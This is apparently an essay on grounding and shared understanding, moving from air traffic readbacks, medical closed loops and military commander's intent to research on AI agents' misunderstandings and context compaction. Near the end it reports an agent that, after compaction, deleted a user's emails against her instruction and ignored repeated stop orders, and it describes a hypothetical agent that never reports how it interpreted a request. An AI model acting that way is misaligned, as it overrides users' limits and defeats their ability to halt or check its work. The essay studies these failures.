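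Deng and colleagues worked from transcripts that trained controllers had made. A system in a control room would have to transcribe noisy radio speech itself. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, measured how much accuracy this loses, using recordings from Iceland. Their software correctly extracted 88% of the commands in pilots' messages from perfect transcripts, but only 71% from automatic ones. It still detected 81% of the readback errors in real recordings.

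The German Aerospace Center, which led this work, compared the software's detection rate of 82% with 40% to 60% for people (DLR, 2023). But controllers caught 60% to 89% of wrong readbacks in the four American studies, so the software's advantage may be much smaller. It could still be useful if it catches mistakes that controllers miss.

Comparing a readback with the instruction cannot detect a misunderstanding if the crew repeats the words correctly. Deng and colleagues cite the 2024 collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport as a reason to automate this check. A controller had told a coast guard crew that they were "number one" and should taxi to a holding point short of the runway. The crew read this back correctly, according to the transcript released by Japan's transport ministry, but then went onto the runway, where a landing airliner hit their plane. Because the readback was correct, a program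 checking it would probably have found no error.

### Closed loops in emergency medicine

Trauma and resuscitation teams use a similar routine called *closed-loop communication*. As *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* describes it, the sender makes a "call-out," the receiver repeats it in a "check-back," and the sender confirms that the repetition is right.

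Researchers define a closed loop differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* required only an audible repetition of the order. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, a trial in veterinary training, also required the sender to name the receiver and confirm the reply. *Effects of Blindfold on Leadership in Pediatric Resuscitation Simulation* required a named receiver, an audible reply and a report when the task was done.

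Suppose a leader says, "Ines, give one milligram of epinephrine." Ines repeats the order, the leader says yes, and Ines gives the drug without saying that she has done so. The loop is closed under the first two definitions but open under the third. The difference matters because a leader who never hears that the drug was given may order it again.

In *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, medical and nursing students treated simulated emergencies. Loops mostly broke because the leader didn't address the order to a particular person or the nursing student didn't confirm it. Scenarios were more orderly when students completed the loop, but the stress and inexperience that made students forget to confirm could also have made the rest of their work less orderly.

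Broken loops also waste time. *Assessment of Non-Routine Events and Significant Physiological Disturbances during Emergency Department Evaluation*, a video study of children with head injuries, found that bedside staff often had to repeat their findings to the team's leaders. They stopped what they were doing each time, which briefly delayed care.

The evidence that closed loops speed up treatment is mostly correlational. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma*, a review, reports that closed loops are associated with faster and more efficient resuscitation. Some of this association may come from naming a person, since an order shouted to the whole room can leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. Leaders may also be more likely to close the loop on simple orders, which take less time anyway. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams* includes a simulation study in which leaders'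 communication and teamwork scores correlated with their teams' scores (r = .60). But these scores covered far more than closing loops, and a good leader raises the team's score directly by being part of the team.

Repeating an order can catch a dose that the nurse misheard, but it can catch one that the leader got wrong only if the nurse knows better. In one of the student scenarios, the leader was unsure how often to give epinephrine. A nursing student suggested every three to five minutes, and another pointed out that it was still too soon for the next dose. The second student could have repeated the order perfectly without considering whether the dose was due.

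### Repeating and restating

On the joint action ladder, repeating a message shows that the receiver perceived the words. Restating its meaning, or saying what one will do next, also gives evidence of understanding. Klein and colleagues consider the best reply to be one in which the receiver says what they will do next. If the coast guard crew at Haneda had said they were about to enter the runway, the controller could have stopped them.

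But the restatement has to be clear. At Tenerife, the first officer said the plane was "at takeoff", which could mean it was waiting or already moving.

Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back works well in general. In their example, Veronica sent Dave the slides for the talk in Vienna but not the handouts. If she had told Gary that she had sent the file named "Scotland," he might have asked about the other materials. But they think she would have given that much detail only if she was unsure whether to send the handouts, and then she would simply have asked. She had no reason to report back because she didn't see anything to ask about.

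This is a good objection to letting the receiver decide whether to read back, but it is weaker against a routine of reading back every time. Pilots read back instructions whether or not they feel unsure, and a doctor using I-PASS sums up every patient. If Veronica's office had worked this way, Gary would have heard from her even though she saw no problem.

Gary might still have missed the misunderstanding. "I've sent Dave the presentation" would have repeated the word they understood differently. "I've sent him one file, with the slides" would have been better, but Gary would have had to notice that something was missing from it. Suppose a restatement exposes half of all misunderstandings, and the sender notices 68% of those, as controllers did with wrong readbacks. Restating every request would then catch about 34% of misunderstandings, while restating only one in ten would catch about 3%.

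Those numbers are only illustrative. The research on handoffs doesn't provide real ones, because the I-PASS studies tested the receiver's summary only as part of a larger program. The Lego experiment offers indirect support. Its directors learned from watching the builder's hands, and people who say what they are about to do give their partners some of the same information.

Restating also takes longer than repeating, and a radio channel can carry only one speaker at a time. In the Kansas City recordings, pilots and controllers were talking 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. Repetition is usually enough for them because most instructions call for a standard action, and a pilot who has heard "heading 180" correctly has little to interpret. Gary's request, by contrast, left Veronica to work out what a presentation included.

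## Stating intent so that instructions survive change

A pilot told to turn to heading 180 will usually do so within seconds, while the reason for the turn still holds. But many instructions have to last for hours or days. Even if the receiver understands and repeats such an instruction correctly, it can fail because the situation has changed.

### Why detailed instructions go stale

Each step in a plan assumes a situation that the planner expects. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a supervisor who tells people to carry out a procedure at a certain time, expecting a particular situation by then. If the situation is different, the procedure may be wrong. Supervisors seldom write down the situation they expect, so the people carrying out the procedure may not know what it depended on. Even if they notice a change, they can't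 tell which parts of the instruction were essential and which were only convenient.

More detail can make a plan more fragile, because every added step brings another assumption. If each assumption independently has a 95% chance of holding, a ten-step plan has a 60% chance of surviving intact, and a 20-step plan has a 36% chance. The planner can add contingency steps, but only for changes she foresees. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians guided through a task by expert-system software, in which the correct way to solve a problem differed from the planned one in 78% of cases.

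When procedures no longer fit the situation, people can err in two ways. Studies of nuclear power plants in the 1980s found that some operators kept following rules by rote when conditions called for something else. Others adapted, but without the knowledge they needed to do it well. Telling everyone to be more flexible might reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, and stricter discipline might do the reverse. Supervisors state the purpose of an instruction hoping to reduce both.

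### One order in three versions

In an invented example, Captain Ruiz sends Lieutenant Park's platoon out before dawn. The first version of her order contains only steps:

"Drive to Alden, cross the bridge, and hold the hill on the far side until noon."

Park finds that the bridge has collapsed, and he can't reach Ruiz by radio. He could wait for instructions, or he could drive to the next bridge, five miles north, and come back along the far bank to the hill. The detour would follow as much of the order as he still can, but he can't tell whether it would do any good.

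The second version adds a purpose:

"This will keep the enemy away from our field hospital, on this side of the river, until the last patients leave at noon."

Park can now work out that the hill mattered because it overlooks the enemy's route to the Alden bridge. The enemy can't cross the collapsed bridge, so holding the hill would no longer protect the hospital. They will probably try the north bridge, so he should go there and stay on the hospital's side. But because he doesn't know that Ruiz expects a friendly company back across that bridge at ten, he might also block it and trap them.

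In the third version, Ruiz gives the purpose and the limits, and offers the steps only as a suggestion:

"Keep the enemy away from the field hospital until the last patients leave at noon. I expect them to come through Alden, so I'd hold the hill beyond the bridge, but how you do it is up to you. Leave the north bridge open, because B Company is coming back over it at ten. If you don't think you can hold them off until noon, warn the hospital at once."

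Park can now guard the north bridge from the near bank and keep the road clear for B Company. Ruiz did not foresee the collapse in any of the three versions. The last version takes about 70 words instead of 16, but it leaves Park freer to choose what to do.

### From Prussia to current doctrine

The purpose and desired outcome in an order like this are called the *commander's intent*. According to the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), a clear statement of intent should help subordinates achieve the results their commander wants without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. The statement may also name a few key tasks for the force as a whole. The manual recommends keeping the statement to a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

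*Mission command* is the wider approach of letting subordinates make decisions suited to the situation. NATO's *AJP-01* includes it among the basic tenets of the alliance's joint doctrine. In the U.S. Army's version, subordinates follow their orders until they realize the orders no longer suit the situation. They must then act to achieve the commander's intent and report as soon as they can, though they should try to contact the commander first if there is time. They must also weigh the benefit of changing course against the risk of losing coordination with other units.

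The idea comes from *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics," which Prussian reformers developed after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena in 1806 (the Army manual gives the date as 1809). They realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable much beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. The German army wrote this approach into its regulations in 1888.

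The U.S. Army's 1905 field regulations warned against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive or its author could not predict the circumstances. Such an order should "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means." The term "commander's intent" entered the Army's main operations manual in 1982.

### What to tell people

Gary Klein, whose work with colleagues on common ground appears in earlier sections, described seven kinds of information that help someone understand what another person wants. *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)* (Batista, 2008) reproduces the list from Klein's book *Sources of Power*. The examples in parentheses come from Ruiz's order.

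1. The purpose of the task (getting the patients out safely).
2. The objective, or a picture of the desired outcome (no enemy at the hospital before noon).
3. The sequence of steps in the plan (cross at Alden, then hold the hill).
4. The rationale for the plan (the enemy will probably come through Alden).
5. Key decisions that may come up (when to warn the hospital).
6. Anti-goals, or outcomes to avoid (trapping B Company).
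7. Constraints and other considerations (leave the north bridge open).

Not every request needs all seven. Batista, a leadership coach, says people often explain too little about their goals and too much about the plan. Klein left timetables and resources off the list because he thought they would make people inflexible. That exclusion seems too sweeping for an order like Ruiz's, where noon is part of the objective. But it helps that she explained why she chose noon, because if the last patients leave at eleven, Park will know that his job is done.

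The organizational theorist Karl Weick gives a shorter sequence for a spoken briefing. In Weick's *South Canyon Revisited*, the leader explains what she thinks the group faces, what she thinks they should do, why, and what they should keep an eye on. She then tells them to talk to her, which is their chance to say what is unclear or won't work. (Klein and Weick each credit the other with inventing the sequence, as Batista discovered.)

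Weick was writing about a Colorado wildfire that killed 14 firefighters on July 6, 1994. The evening before, one crew had handed the fire over by radio after leaving the scene. The departing commander assumed that the incoming leader would look at the fire from the air and decide what to do. He did not think smokejumpers, who parachute in to fight fires, needed more guidance. Nobody told a crew that joined the smokejumpers how the local oak burns when dry, or that fires had spread quickly through it in the previous few days. Both omissions fit the start of the fundamental common ground breakdown.

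One smokejumper, Quentin Rhoades, had decided not to help cut a firebreak downhill, which is dangerous. When others arrived and started digging, he concluded that he must have missed something. A leader who had explained the plan and asked for reactions might have heard his doubts. Official investigators listed safety briefings as a significant factor in the deaths, though nobody can say whether better briefings would have saved anyone. The standard briefing checklist for American wildfire crews, NWCG's *Operational Briefings*, now includes the leader's intent.

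### An experiment with four battalions

Shattuck and Woods tested how well stated intent guided officers in four U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander and his staff turned an order from a higher headquarters into their own order, which included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then wrote orders for their companies and briefed the battalion commander on them.

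An investigator read the orders and devised two unexpected events for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company did better than expected and had to decide what to do next. The investigator judged that the statement of intent had enough information to guide the company commander in both cases.

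Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders thought aloud on video as they decided what to do. The battalion commander then watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his intent.

The battalion commander judged that the response matched his intent in 17 of the 32 cases (53%). Shattuck and Woods thought this was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander stayed in place, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misread the information. In another three, the response was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines." Without these six, 11 of the 32 responses matched (34%).

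When a major event on a neighboring part of the battlefield threatened the whole operation, some officers would not leave their assigned mission. A few put off acting until they had more information. Others departed from the plan but chose badly. One ordered a response that his company could not have completed in time, because he had misjudged tactics, time and distance.

Officers whose responses matched had first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and to procedures, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. The unsuccessful officers generally did not refer to the statement. This may help explain both kinds of error, since someone who ignores the purpose has little basis for judging whether the plan still fits or an alternative is better. Another possible explanation is that more capable officers are more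 likely both to consult the statement and to choose well.

The intent statements may have been part of the problem. Commanders had learned to include a purpose, a method and an end state. The method was often very specific and described only one path to the objective, which was little help when something unexpected blocked that path. Klein had earlier collected 97 intent statements from Army commanders, and the longest was 484 words.

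The experiment had no group that worked without a statement of intent, so it can't show how much the statements helped. It also measured agreement with the battalion commander's answer, and a different response might have served his purpose just as well. Shattuck and Woods reclassified six apparent matches as failures but don't report looking for good alternatives among the 15 mismatches. With only 32 cases, the 34% match rate is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 52%, even if the cases were independent.

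Still, the officers had done much of what grounding researchers would recommend. The battalion commanders stated their intent, and the company commanders explained their own plans in reply. That briefing could show whether a company commander understood the plan, but not necessarily what he would do if it failed.

Shattuck and Woods suggest checking how well people have understood the intent by asking them about hypothetical situations. Ruiz could ask Park what he would do if the bridge were down. If he said that he would find another way to the hill, she would know that he had missed the point of the order. The question might help even if something else unexpected happened instead.

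### Training, trust and other people's plans

A short statement of intent leaves a lot for the receiver to work out. Park can guess that the enemy will head for the north bridge only if he knows something about tactics. The U.S. Army manual therefore makes mission command depend on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding.

Trust matters because a subordinate who expects punishment for departing from the plan will probably stick to it, however clearly the commander has explained the purpose. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of its training and doctrine command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere." Some saw a large difference between what the Army taught and what happened in practice.

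Working together for longer may not be enough to prevent misunderstandings. The company commanders in the experiment had served under their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a benefit, but the result fits the experiments in which friends and spouses overestimated how well they understood each other. Some officers also disagreed with their superiors about what standard military terms meant, much as Gary and Veronica understood "presentation" differently in the Vienna case.

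Even people who understand the purpose correctly can get in each other's way. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a lot of independence. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later concluded that he had relied too much on improvisation without strong control.

The U.S. Army manual therefore recommends tighter control when several units must coordinate closely, as in an air assault, and looser control for operations such as a pursuit. Ruiz provides some of this coordination in the order's line about B Company, by telling Park what other people need from him.

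### Purpose and authority

Knowing the purpose of a task can tempt people to break its limits. Suppose enemy vehicles approach the north bridge at 9:30, while B Company is still on the far side. Blocking the bridge would help protect the hospital, which is Park's purpose. But Ruiz has to weigh the patients' safety against B Company's, and she kept that decision for herself. Knowing why she wants the hospital protected does not give Park the authority to decide for her.

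Army doctrine can seem contradictory here. The U.S. Army manual treats the intent as the boundary of a subordinate's initiative and tells commanders to identify decisions that only they may make. It also tells subordinates to depart from their orders if the orders no longer fit and they can't reach the commander. To follow both, a subordinate has to know which instructions are suggested methods and which are limits. Ruiz made this clear by saying that Park could choose how to do the job but had to leave the bridge open.

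Limits can also become outdated. If B Company crosses at eight instead of ten, Ruiz's reason for keeping the bridge open no longer applies. Because she told Park the reason, he can recognize this and ask her to lift the limit, but he can't be sure that nobody else needs the bridge. Ruiz could have prevented this uncertainty by saying whether the limit ends once B Company is across or holds until she lifts it. The first option works better if they lose radio contact. The second is safer when an action would be hard to undo, such as destroying the bridge, although Park may then miss a chance to protect the hospital.

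A person who delegates a long task to an AI agent has to make similar choices. Suppose Nadia asks an agent to move old videos from a shared drive to an archive, and to delete nothing until she confirms. The archive turns out to be full. An agent given only the steps might stop there. If Nadia has also explained that she needs space for a backup tonight, the agent could look for another archive or compress some files. But the same explanation makes deleting the videos look helpful, which she has ruled out until she confirms.

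This argument is an analogy with human teams, and an experiment on army officers can't show whether AI agents would behave the same way. Researchers could test this by adapting Shattuck and Woods's design. Some agents would get only steps, some steps and a purpose, and some a purpose with limits. All would then face the same surprise, and users would judge the responses without knowing which instructions each agent had received. The researchers would need to count broken limits separately from completed tasks, because a stated purpose could increase both. They would also need to check that the limits were still in the agent's context window when the surprise came.

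## AI agents that presume shared understanding

AI agents can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, often from a single request. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures this with the *time horizon*. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time people need for software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

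The 27 hours are how long the work would take a person. An agent may finish much sooner, and it fails about half the tasks of that length. The figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions.

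A bigger caveat is that these tasks have checkable answers, so somebody has already decided what counts as success. Everyday requests are vaguer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies found in their own work. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Real work is messy partly because people leave out whatever they think is obvious.

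### How a guess becomes part of the work

Suppose Maya asks an agent for a report on the customers her company lost last year, and for letters to win them back. By "lost" she means customers who canceled their contracts, but the agent uses a field in the company's database that marks anyone who has bought nothing for six months.

It then finds that the northern region lost the most customers, looks for reasons, and drafts 400 letters. Each step fits the ones before it, so checking the report against the letters would reveal nothing wrong. The agent correctly tells Maya that the regional analysis is complete and the letters are ready, but it doesn't tell her how it interpreted "lost."

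This is the fundamental common ground breakdown, with Maya as partner A. She believes the agent knows what she means, nothing prompts the agent to ask, and she takes the lack of a question as a sign that it does know. If she starts out 90% sure that it knows, but it asks about only one missing detail in ten, not being asked should raise her confidence to just 91%.

### How often models check

Early language models did much less grounding than people. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2023) gave models the same conversations that people had taken part in and compared the replies. The models' replies were 77.5% less likely to contain a *grounding act*, such as asking for clarification, acknowledging what the other person said, or following up on it. The researchers suspected that this came from training models to follow instructions and produce answers that people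 prefer.

That figure doesn't show how often the models misunderstood. Some grounding acts are only polite, and Clark and Brennan also count a fitting next turn as evidence of understanding. But a report on the wrong customers looks like a fitting reply to Maya's request, so an agent that skips the question and delivers the work removes the easiest chance to catch the mistake.

A later paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), labels the grounding acts of both the person and the model. It separates acts that move a conversation forward from those that address a possible failure or resolve an ambiguity. This distinction matters because a model could produce many acknowledgments without ever asking a necessary question.

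### The same task, given in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a model has to work with part of a request. They split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One was a math problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, with at most one new piece in each.

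A model that is told how fast someone makes snowballs and how many they need, but not that some melt, can calculate an answer of three hours when the right answer is five. It could instead ask whether anything else affects the number of snowballs.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving math problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. They ran each instruction ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it came all at once. To check whether the splitting had lost information, they also gave the models all the pieces in a single message. Scores were then about 95% as high as with the original instruction.

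Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, the researchers compared the 90th-percentile score of the ten runs with the 10th-percentile score. Splitting the instruction lowered the higher score by 16% and more than doubled the gap between the two, to about 50 points out of 100. A model that could solve a task might therefore fail it on the next try. In a smaller experiment with two models, the same inconsistency appeared even when the instruction was split into only two pieces.

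Laban and colleagues identified several causes. The models offered complete solutions too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those solutions when more information arrived. They also wrote long replies, which left more room for assumptions, and gave less weight to the middle of the conversation than to its first and last messages. Two models that reasoned at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, did no better, and their replies were about a third longer than the others'.

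Repeating the user's messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces over several messages and 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message. When the simulated user ended the longer conversation by restating every piece, it scored 76.6. The last message then contained everything the model needed, and the model had already made several attempts, so something in the earlier conversation was lowering its score.

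The test differed from real use in ways that could have made the models look either worse or better. Real users seldom reveal one fact at a time, and Laban and colleagues admit that doing so may seem adversarial. Nobody told the models that more information was coming. But the simulated user always supplied every fact in the end, and Laban and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version that each conversation was scored on its best answer, however early it came. Someone who uses an agent's final report doesn't benefit from a better earlier draft.

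### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar comparison on five models. Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5, 19 for the older GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B. These drops are in points, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%, which is a percentage of the original score. The two newest models lost the least, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost only about five points less than GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

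The loss also appears when a model can look things up. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models searched a collection of documents to answer questions. When the question came in pieces, accuracy fell by 11.7% on average if each search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% if it used only the latest message. Sometimes the search missed the right documents because the wording had changed. Other times it found them, but the model failed to put the evidence together. With certain search methods, repeating the earlier clues almost closed the gap.

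Real conversations show a similar pattern, though the cause is less clear. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on series of medical questions that patients asked. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on the first follow-up. The follow-ups may have been harder, and the results can't rule this out because the test has no version in which the patient asks everything at once.

These experiments involve conversations of a few messages, but an agent may take hundreds of steps. Its position is worse than a chatbot's in one respect, because the simulated users kept supplying missing information, while Maya may say nothing until she gets her report.

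### When old information stays

An agent can also remember an instruction accurately but keep following it after it is out of date. Suppose Maya tells her agent in March to send drafts to Leo, and it saves this in a memory file. In June, Leo changes jobs. The agent then sends him confidential figures he should no longer see. The same problem can occur if an agent keeps following Monday's plan after Maya has changed her priorities.

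Better recall doesn't solve this problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests retention, meaning whether personal assistants can still use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers deep into a long conversation, while the open models degraded much more. To test updating, researchers would have to change a fact partway through and check whether the assistant used the new one and revised any conclusions it had drawn from the old one. If Maya corrects the meaning of "lost," for example, the agent has to reconsider the northern region as well as the list of customers.

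Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence about this second difficulty. In their split conversations, a model wrote its early replies before it knew all the requirements, and those replies stayed in the conversation. The researchers replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged," kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

On the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, this fixed 303 of 595 failures (51%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. Some answers would probably have changed on a second run anyway. Padding the replacements to the original length worked just as well, so the benefit did not come merely from shortening the conversation.

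Deleting the earlier replies helped most when models had to issue commands to other software. It made them worse at writing code, perhaps because their earlier code was partly right and gave them something to build on. A rule that discards everything old would therefore also discard useful work. When the researchers replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong, 58% of the replacements made no difference, and a reply's position was a poor predictor of whether it mattered.

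When a conversation goes wrong, Laban's team recommends that users ask the model to summarize their requests, then start a new conversation from the summary. The latest message alone may not be enough, since *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that in about half of the conversations it examined, some part of what the user wanted appeared only in earlier messages. But a summary can also leave something out, which is a risk when software automatically compacts an agent's context.

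### What the user can see

Maya could correct the agent if she knew what it had assumed, but she sees only a few status messages and then a finished report, none of which mention its assumptions. People may also give less feedback when more is needed. In the puzzle benchmark described earlier, people corrected GPT-4.1 less often when they couldn't see its progress.

Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners about working with language models. Interviewees described having to work out what had gone wrong, reconstruct the missing assumptions and steer the model back to the task. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "weak collaboration," because it looks like a partnership but the person does most of the repair. Some teams ask the model to restate its assumptions or summarize where the task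 stands. Practitioners found this worth doing, but the interviews did not measure how many errors it catches.

A vague challenge is a poor substitute for a specific correction. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested follow-up messages on factual questions that small open models kept getting wrong. Messages that did not contain an answer led to a correction in fewer than 15% of cases for every model tested. In a later run with two of the models, asking again worked at most about 2% of the time. The models may have lacked the facts, so the test doesn't isolate misunderstanding. But Maya's agent also lacks information about what she means by "lost", and asking "Are you sure?" wouldn't supply it.

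In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues argue that users need to be able to check an agent's plans, actions and understanding of their goals before it does something irreversible. For Maya, one line at the top of the plan would be enough: "I'm counting customers as lost if they bought nothing for six months." She could read it in seconds and would have to reply only if it was wrong. This works if the agent treats the definition as a choice worth mentioning. But if it lists 60 choices, she may miss the important one.

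### When an agent should ask

Questions have a cost too. Each one interrupts the user, and the agent may sit idle until she replies. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work on dialogue systems that treated asking as a decision under uncertainty, in which the system weighs its doubts about the user's goals against the costs and benefits of each action. In its simplest form, the agent should ask when

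*p* × *W* > *Q*,

where *p* is the chance that its guess is wrong, *W* is the cost of a wrong guess, and *Q* is the cost of asking.

Suppose answering a question takes Maya five minutes, including the time she needs to get back to her own work. If there is a 20% chance that the agent has the wrong definition of "lost," and correcting the finished report would take her three hours, a guess would use 36 minutes of her time on average, so the agent should ask. It may be even less sure which colors she wants in the charts, but if there is a 50% chance of a wrong choice and she can fix it in two minutes, a guess would use only one minute on average.

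The rule also favors asking before other work depends on the answer and before any irreversible step, such as sending the letters. If Maya is asleep, *Q* includes the hours until she wakes, so the agent may do better to carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Laban and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often agents should ask questions in practice, because it didn't penalize models for questioning the simulated user, or for giving a wrong early answer if they later got it right. A study could test this by giving the same long tasks to agents that ask more or less often, then adding up the time users spend answering questions and redoing work. It should also check whether people still read the questions carefully after the first dozen.

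The rule's weak point is *p*, the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, because the agent can estimate it only if it has considered an alternative. If it never considers that "lost" could mean something else, it treats *p* as zero and doesn't ask, however high the stakes. Lowering the threshold for questions would then produce more questions about chart colors and none about what "lost" means. A possible remedy is to require the agent to look for a second reading of each important term before it starts.

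### Whether an agent has to "understand"

One can describe nearly all of this without deciding whether a language model understands anything. Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean operational alignment, such as the person and the agent making the same inferences about the current state of the world. They say explicitly that they are not suggesting agents understand as people do. Researchers can count clarifying questions, compare an agent's actions with what the user wanted, or edit its earlier replies and see whether the result changes. Even the basic breakdown requires only that Maya believes the agent knows what she means and that nothing leads the agent to ask.

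The word "understanding" matters more when people use it to predict behavior. If a colleague restates a request correctly, Maya can reasonably expect him to apply it to a case neither of them mentioned, such as a customer who canceled and came back. She can't be sure an agent will do the same, because it might restate the request perfectly and still use the wrong database field. Researchers can measure how well an agent's restatements predict its later actions, and the results may differ between models and tasks.

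Examining a model's internal states doesn't yet replace such tests. Li and colleagues searched Qwen3-14B's internal states for signs of which earlier replies were affecting its final answer. Influential replies tended to leave larger traces in later states, but no single measure worked across all the tasks they studied.

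## Instructions lost when an AI agent's context is summarized

Laban's team recommends restarting a confused conversation from a summary, which the user can read and correct first. On a long task, the agent's software usually has a model write the summary, and the agent resumes work before the user sees it.

### How compaction works

Suppose Nadia, who wants old videos moved off a shared drive, has told her agent to delete nothing until she confirms. This is a side constraint, because it limits how the agent may do the task without being part of the goal. It sits near the start of the context window, and every file list and error message the agent receives fills more of the space after it. Compaction then has four steps:

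1. The software counts the *tokens* in the window (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and starts compaction when they reach a threshold.
2. A model, usually the one running the agent, receives the history with a request to summarize it so that the work can continue.
3. The software replaces the history with the summary.
4. The agent continues from the summary.

The threshold is typically 90% to 95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). If the summary omits Nadia's instruction, the agent has no sign that anything is missing, which puts it in the position of partner B in the fundamental common ground breakdown. Nadia, as partner A, may still be able to scroll up and see her instruction, which gives her one more reason to assume the agent has it.

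A summary of a long history has to leave out most of it. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight models summarized histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The longest history was 48 times as long as the shortest, but its summary was only about three times as long as the shortest history's summary, and about 3% as long as the original. Asking for a "very detailed" summary made little difference. When the models summarized the same history ten times, the results generally varied more for longer histories, so an instruction could survive in one run and disappear in the next.

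### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she had connected to her email (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarizing of the agent's context, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

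At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that," then "Stop don't do anything," then "STOP OPENCLAW." The agent kept going until she ran to the computer and shut it down. She wrote, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

The agent's commands fit her explanation. One command was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its "keep list." The agent evidently still had a goal and a record of its progress, but it no longer acted on the instruction to wait.

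Even so, this explanation depends on Yue's own diagnosis, since none of the published accounts reproduces the summary. Losing the first instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored three later orders to stop. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's settings, but may have missed one. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose description is AI-generated, puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

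Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake." The test inbox was too small to fill the context window, so it could not have revealed the problem.

### An inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar task in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and compaction began at 100,000. Afterwards, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

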